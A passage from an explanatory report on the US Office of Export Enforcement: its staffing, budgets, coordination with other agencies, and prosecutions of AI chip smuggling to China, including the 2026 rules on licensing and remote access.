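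OAC's staff are compliance specialists without police powers, and most of their cases end in civil penalties or warnings. OEE's agents become involved if the evidence points to a willful violation, which is a crime, or if the case needs a search warrant.

### Field offices, staff and money

OEE is headquartered in Washington and has nine field offices, in or near Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Phoenix, San Jose and Washington. A special agent in charge runs each field office. Smaller resident offices cover Atlanta, Houston and Portland, although by October 2026 BIS listed Atlanta as a field office in its contact list.

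OEE also places agents inside other agencies' offices. In June 2025 it had them in 18 cities:

| Host agency | Cities |
|---|---|
| FBI | Northeast and Midwest: Cincinnati, Minneapolis, New Haven, Pittsburgh, St. Louis; South: Charlotte, Memphis, Savannah, Tampa; West: Las Vegas, Sacramento, Salt Lake City, San Diego, Seattle |
| Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon's fraud and technology-theft investigators | Denver, San Antonio |
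| Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) | Baltimore, Detroit |

This lets a small office cover a large country inexpensively. OEE had about 150 criminal investigators in June 2025, up from 66 in 1993.

BIS's budget documents give money and positions for the enforcement side as a whole, which includes OEA, OAC and the officers abroad:

| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Positions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
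| 2024 | $86 million | 247 | Enacted |
| 2026 | $192 million | 473 | Requested in June 2025 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | Funded |
| 2027 | $301 million | 669 | Requested |

The last two rows come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, which Kessler (2026) presented to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. The White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), a chapter of the federal budget, puts enforcement spending for fiscal 2025 at $91 million.

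Congress provided only about a third of the increase that the administration wanted for 2026. The 2027 request is larger and includes 290 more agents, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). A House spending bill would give BIS the full $450 million requested for all its work, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

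BIS has to hire and train someone before a funded position gives it another agent. GAO counted 585 funded positions across the whole bureau in fiscal 2024, but the White House reports the equivalent of 497 full-time staff in fiscal 2025.

In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. A year later Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, which may include posts that BIS had not yet filled. The 2027 request would raise that number to 65.

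The Bureau of Industry and Security's main argument for more money is its caseload. In its budget request, the bureau told Congress that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and HSI agents on similar work had 6 to 10. The request's summary gives the bureau's average as 26. These are the bureau's figures in support of its own request, and agencies may count cases differently, but the gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

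Lutnick also argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Figures for fiscal 2025 in Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) seem to support this. Export Enforcement received $87 million that year and brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures.

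But $95 million of the penalties came from a single civil settlement with the design software company Cadence. The year before, fines, forfeitures and restitution totaled about $30 million, far less than the enforcement budget. Whether these sums exceed the budget depends heavily on whether a large company settles that year, and a good smuggling investigation may bring in no money.

### Cases that belong to several agencies

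When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the inspectors and investigators of OEE's old rival, the Customs Service, went into separate agencies within the new department. The inspectors now work for Customs and Border Protection, which controls the ports, and the investigators' export cases passed to what became HSI.

HSI can investigate illegal exports of weapons and dual-use items, along with almost every other kind of smuggling. The FBI becomes involved mainly through counterintelligence, when a foreign government may be behind a purchase. OEE's jurisdiction is narrower, covering only the EAR and a few related laws, so HSI or the FBI usually handles cases about rifles or missiles that need a State Department license.

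The FBI, HSI and OEE can all have jurisdiction over the same dual-use case. If a Chinese military institute uses a front company to buy American sensors, the FBI may be watching the institute, HSI may be tracking the shipments, and OEE may have opened a case on the seller. Each has resources the others need. The FBI has intelligence sources, and HSI has offices abroad and close ties to border inspectors. OEE has specialists in the export rules and can turn to BIS for administrative penalties when a prosecution fails or is not possible.

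The agencies can also interfere with one another's investigations. An agent who interviews a suspect too early may ruin another agency's undercover operation, and two agencies may unknowingly investigate each other's informants.

President Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center in November 2010 to prevent this. HSI hosts the center, a Homeland Security official directs it, and Commerce and the Justice Department each supply a deputy director. Agencies submit the names of people and companies they are investigating, and the center's staff check them against other agencies' cases. If two agencies have the same target, the center puts them in touch so they can work together or agree on who will do what. It also helps investigators get information from the intelligence agencies.

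The center has limited authority because Obama's order gave no agency first claim on export cases and left each one's powers unchanged. It can reveal conflicts and help settle them, but it depends on the agencies to cooperate. The center is still an improvement on 1993, when Commerce and Customs had no comparable place to take their disputes. Joint work also seems more routine now. Agents who share an office with the FBI have less reason to hide a case from it, and since 2023 the Disruptive Technology Strike Force has put investigators from several agencies on the same teams as prosecutors.

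### The plan to move the agents to Homeland Security

The coordination center was part of a larger plan. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed to rebuild the export control system around one licensing agency, one list of controlled items, one computer system and one agency to coordinate enforcement. As part of the enforcement changes, it wanted to move OEE's agents to Homeland Security and combine them with HSI's.

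The administration wanted to end the duplication, as had the prosecutors who favored a transfer in 1993. It also argued that the agents sometimes disrupted each other's investigations. Unlike a common boss, a coordination center cannot order two agencies to cooperate.

Bartlett and Poling replied in 2015 that OEE's agents worked better beside the licensing staff, an argument also made in 1993. The agents also learn the rules from the people who apply them.

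BIS's later budget request provides some evidence for this. In 2025 the bureau had 33 engineers and other technical staff making license determinations for enforcement cases, or about one for every five investigators. Their work helps agents obtain warrants and choose which cases to pursue, and the technical staff also testify as witnesses at trial.

That shows how much agents need the licensing staff, but not that the two groups must belong to the same bureau. HSI's agents also ask BIS for license determinations, and many OEE agents work in FBI offices hundreds of miles from any licensing officer. Sharing a bureau probably helps most in administrative cases, where agents, licensing staff and BIS lawyers work on the same file. A merger would also have left out the FBI, so it could not have ended the overlap.

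A stronger objection to the merger is that HSI, like Customs before it, can move its agents to other work. In 2025 the Trump administration shifted many of them to immigration enforcement, and it could have done the same with OEE's agents if the merger had gone through.

Congress never passed the legislation needed to merge the agencies, so the administration carried out the parts of its plan that it could do without Congress. It opened the coordination center in 2012. From 2013 it moved thousands of less sensitive military items from the State Department's control to Commerce's, which gave OEE more to police. In 2018 Congress strengthened the powers of OEE's agents through ECRA and left the agents at Commerce.

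## How AI chips became a leading part of the work

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced that exporters would need a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and that it would normally refuse one. The rule covered chips that exceeded certain speeds both in calculating and in exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the limits to cover those versions too. It also began requiring licenses for sales to companies in other countries if their ultimate parent was based in China. The revised rule took effect that November.

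### Why the chips are hard to police

An H100 fits in a backpack and has typically sold for around $30,000. Buyers usually want several installed in a server. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, one or two trucks could carry $10 million worth of servers.

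Most sales of these chips are legal. Data center operators around the world buy them by the thousand, often through distributors and resellers, so a large order from an unfamiliar company in Malaysia is not suspicious in itself. Each sale in a chain may look lawful until the last, which takes place abroad.

Setting up as a reseller is also easy. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it was founded shortly after the 2022 controls. According to the Department of Justice, export and business records linked the company to at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In another case the alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction. The Department of Justice alleges that its owners and two others sent 400 A100s to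 China in two shipments.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

In February 2023 the Commerce and Justice Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from acquiring sensitive American technology. Agents from OEE, the FBI and HSI work in local teams with federal prosecutors, while analysts in Washington look for leads in trade and intelligence data. A prosecutor who joins a case at the start can tell agents what evidence a court will need, which matters when willfulness is the hardest thing to prove.

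AI was on the strike force's list of technologies from the beginning, but none of its first five cases, announced in May 2023, involved smuggled AI chips. Two concerned networks buying for Russia, and two concerned engineers accused of stealing source code to benefit Chinese competitors. The fifth concerned a Chinese network accused of supplying materials for Iranian weapons.

Most of the large chip prosecutions came in 2025 and 2026. It is hard to tell how much the strike force contributed, because the official announcements of two of the biggest cases credit the individual agencies and do not mention the strike force.

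### Servers through Malaysia and Singapore

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of export-controlled servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore, and then sent them on to China. Kovar reports that they allegedly provided false documents naming permissible buyers and destinations. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying goods rather than paying the exporter for them, so the payments gave investigators a lead. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian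 official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China.

Exporting the servers to Malaysia or Singapore did not require a license at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An inspector in Los Angeles who checked the paperwork would have seen a legal shipment. To win the case, prosecutors will have to prove that Lui knew the servers were really going to China.

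### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

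The allegations against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were unproven when prosecutors announced the case. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no license. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", at American warehouses, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Prosecutors say Yuan helped find inspectors to check the relabeled chips, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and discussed a story that might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment.

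OEE's Dallas field office worked on the case with HSI and the FBI, and the investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips. CyberScoop reported that BIS investigators wrote affidavits for the court.

On the day prosecutors announced the operation, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Hsu's sales remained illegal because he had no license. But the decision weakened the argument that no Chinese customer could safely have an H200. It also put agents in an awkward position, because they were arresting people for smuggling a chip that the White House was allowing Nvidia to sell in China.

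### The dummy servers

The largest case by value involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The company is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route to China. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro and claimed they were for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The buyer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth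 allegedly went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors have not specified how much of the rest was diverted.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work, and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection, and reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

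An end-use check is supposed to catch this kind of diversion, but an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers may miss it. Turning on a random sample of the machines would be a better test, but it takes more time and technical skill.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). According to EconoTimes, the plea agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. That could greatly affect the case against Liaw.

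| Defendants | Charges | Agencies named in the announcement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lui | Conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | FBI, Defense Criminal Investigative Service, OEE | Arrested October 2026; charges unproven |
| Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | OEE, HSI, FBI | Pleaded guilty October 2025 |
| Yuan | Conspiracy to violate ECRA | OEE, HSI, FBI | Arrested November 2025 |
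| Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | OEE, HSI, FBI | Arrested December 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | FBI, BIS | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |

Judges can impose far less than ECRA's 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

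### Cadence and the larger companies

Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold hardware and software to a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. Some of the subsidiary's employees had hidden the real customer from the company's compliance staff. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties after credits, under an arrangement that included a $95 million settlement with BIS.

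A fine of that size is useful against an established company with money and a reputation to protect, but much less so against a shell company. The US Attorney in Houston said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Agents dealing with companies like that have to seize the goods or arrest the people involved.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

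In May 2026 it became unclear whether some sales that OEE might investigate had been illegal. Chinese technology companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere. The 2023 rule plainly required licenses for these sales. In January 2025, however, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system and moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally restore the old text.

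Some sellers and their advisers wondered whether the requirement had ended with the rule that now contained it. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers needed licenses, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The bureau held that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap. It also said companies may have used any such gap to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

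BIS has a good argument that declining to enforce a rule does not repeal the controls that came before it. A seller could still answer that the government caused the confusion. That would be a serious problem for prosecutors, who have to prove willfulness, but it would help the seller less in a civil case. The guidance made it much harder to claim confusion about any sale after May 31, 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

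BIS published its new chip rule on November 19, 2026. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, describes the license requirement for companies with Chinese parents as an existing control, and gives OEE several new things to enforce.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies that are based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

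This should make cases like the one against Lui easier to bring. Under the old rules, a shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur was legal if the servers were staying in Malaysia, so agents had to find out what happened to them afterward. Now an unlicensed shipment to a buyer outside the exemption is a violation when it leaves the United States. BIS can also check the buyer named in a license application before the servers ship.

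Smugglers can choose another country. They may also try to use the exemption for American companies, since Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American. The reporting requirements will help only if someone at BIS reads the reports and checks the suspicious ones.

The rule's second major change concerns remote access. A Chinese company can use a chip it does not possess by renting time on it in a foreign data center. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

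Exporters now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. They also need one if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

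Data centers that were already supplying restricted customers at this scale have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that start later will also need one.

Investigating these cases will differ from tracing a shipment. The servers may be where the exporter said they would be, while the evidence of a violation is in a foreign company's rental contracts, payment records and usage logs. Agents will have to establish how much computing power the customer received and who ultimately owns it. They have no power to search a data center in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's help.

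The rule therefore leaves much of the checking to private companies. Chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. These duties should produce records that agents can ask for later. They also make it harder for a seller to claim it did not know who the customer was, because export law generally treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But a company can carry out its checks and still be deceived, as Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly were.

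### How much of the work has moved to chips

Prosecutors announced at least six chip-smuggling cases between August 2025 and October 2026. In one not yet described, the Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to send chips to China through Thailand. By contrast, none of the five cases the strike force announced in May 2023 involved smuggled AI chips. Dennis counted eleven defendants and about $974 million in four of the newer cases.

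These figures do not show that chips take up most of OEE's time. Open investigations are confidential, so outsiders can compare only the cases that have become public. With about 150 investigators and an average of 23 cases per field agent, OEE probably had a few thousand open cases in 2025, even allowing for agents who share cases or do not work in the field. Even if there were many times more chip investigations than chip prosecutions, they could still be a small share of OEE's open cases.

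OEE still does work that doesn't involve AI chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS used temporary denial orders to ban exports to much of Russia's airline industry. Buyers for Russian weapons factories look for ordinary electronic components that cost a few dollars each, and Iranian networks seek aircraft parts and drone components. In a sworn statement on the Justice Department's website, an OEE agent posted to San Antonio described the job as investigating illegal exports "including firearms and technology".

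The largest civil settlements of recent years involved computing, though not smuggled AI chips. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

AI chips have become the leading subject of OEE's most valuable smuggling cases and of new rules that will create more work for the office. They probably do not account for the most cases. Dollar value also exaggerates their share of the office's work, since a case over $10 million of servers may take no more effort than one over $10,000 of drone parts.

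### Whether the office is large enough

Dennis contrasts the sums in the chip cases with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices the trade. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025, when the whole enforcement side of BIS had $87 million for the year. The comparison proves little, because an investigation can cost less than the goods involved.

The location of BIS's overseas officers is better evidence that the bureau is stretched. Nearly all the chip cases involve Southeast Asia, where its only post in June 2025 was in Singapore. The alleged schemes also ran for a long time. Janford Realtor's lasted more than two years. Lui's shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came in October 2026. Some of that delay may be the time needed to build a case that will stand up in court.

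The administration has asked Congress for far more money, agents and overseas posts, and Congress has provided some of the money. Besides OEE, the FBI and foreign governments pursue export cases. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro-linked case, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, called export violations one of the bureau's highest priorities. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which had allegedly entered China, according to EconoTimes.

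This reply is reasonable for criminal investigations inside the United States, because the FBI and HSI can supply many of the agents. It is less convincing for work that only BIS does, such as reviewing licenses and checking foreign buyers, and the November rule immediately added to that work.

### Why arrests cannot show how much gets through

A rise in arrests could mean that agents are catching a larger share of smugglers, that there is more smuggling, or that agents have moved from other cases to chips. Fines are no better as a measure, since they depend heavily on a few large settlements. Calculating the share caught would require knowing the total, and GAO pointed out in 1993 that nobody counts undetected exports.

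Outside estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If investigators had built cases covering 5,000 of those chips, they would have caught half of the smuggling at the low end but less than 4 percent at the median.

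Another estimate, first reported by the Financial Times and repeated by PC Gamer, is that smugglers sent $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in 2025. Dividing the $974 million in Dennis's four cases by this estimate would be misleading, because the cases cover several years and their total mixes the value of goods with payments received, includes attempted exports, and rests largely on unproven allegations.

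BIS could learn more about diversion by inspecting a random sample of foreign buyers. Most end-use checks go to buyers that officials have some reason to suspect, so officials learn little from the results about everyone else. If inspectors visited 200 randomly chosen buyers and found that 20 could not produce working servers, BIS would have a rough diversion rate for the group it had sampled. The estimate would still miss chips that never appeared in BIS's records, and inspectors would have to make sure the servers were real.
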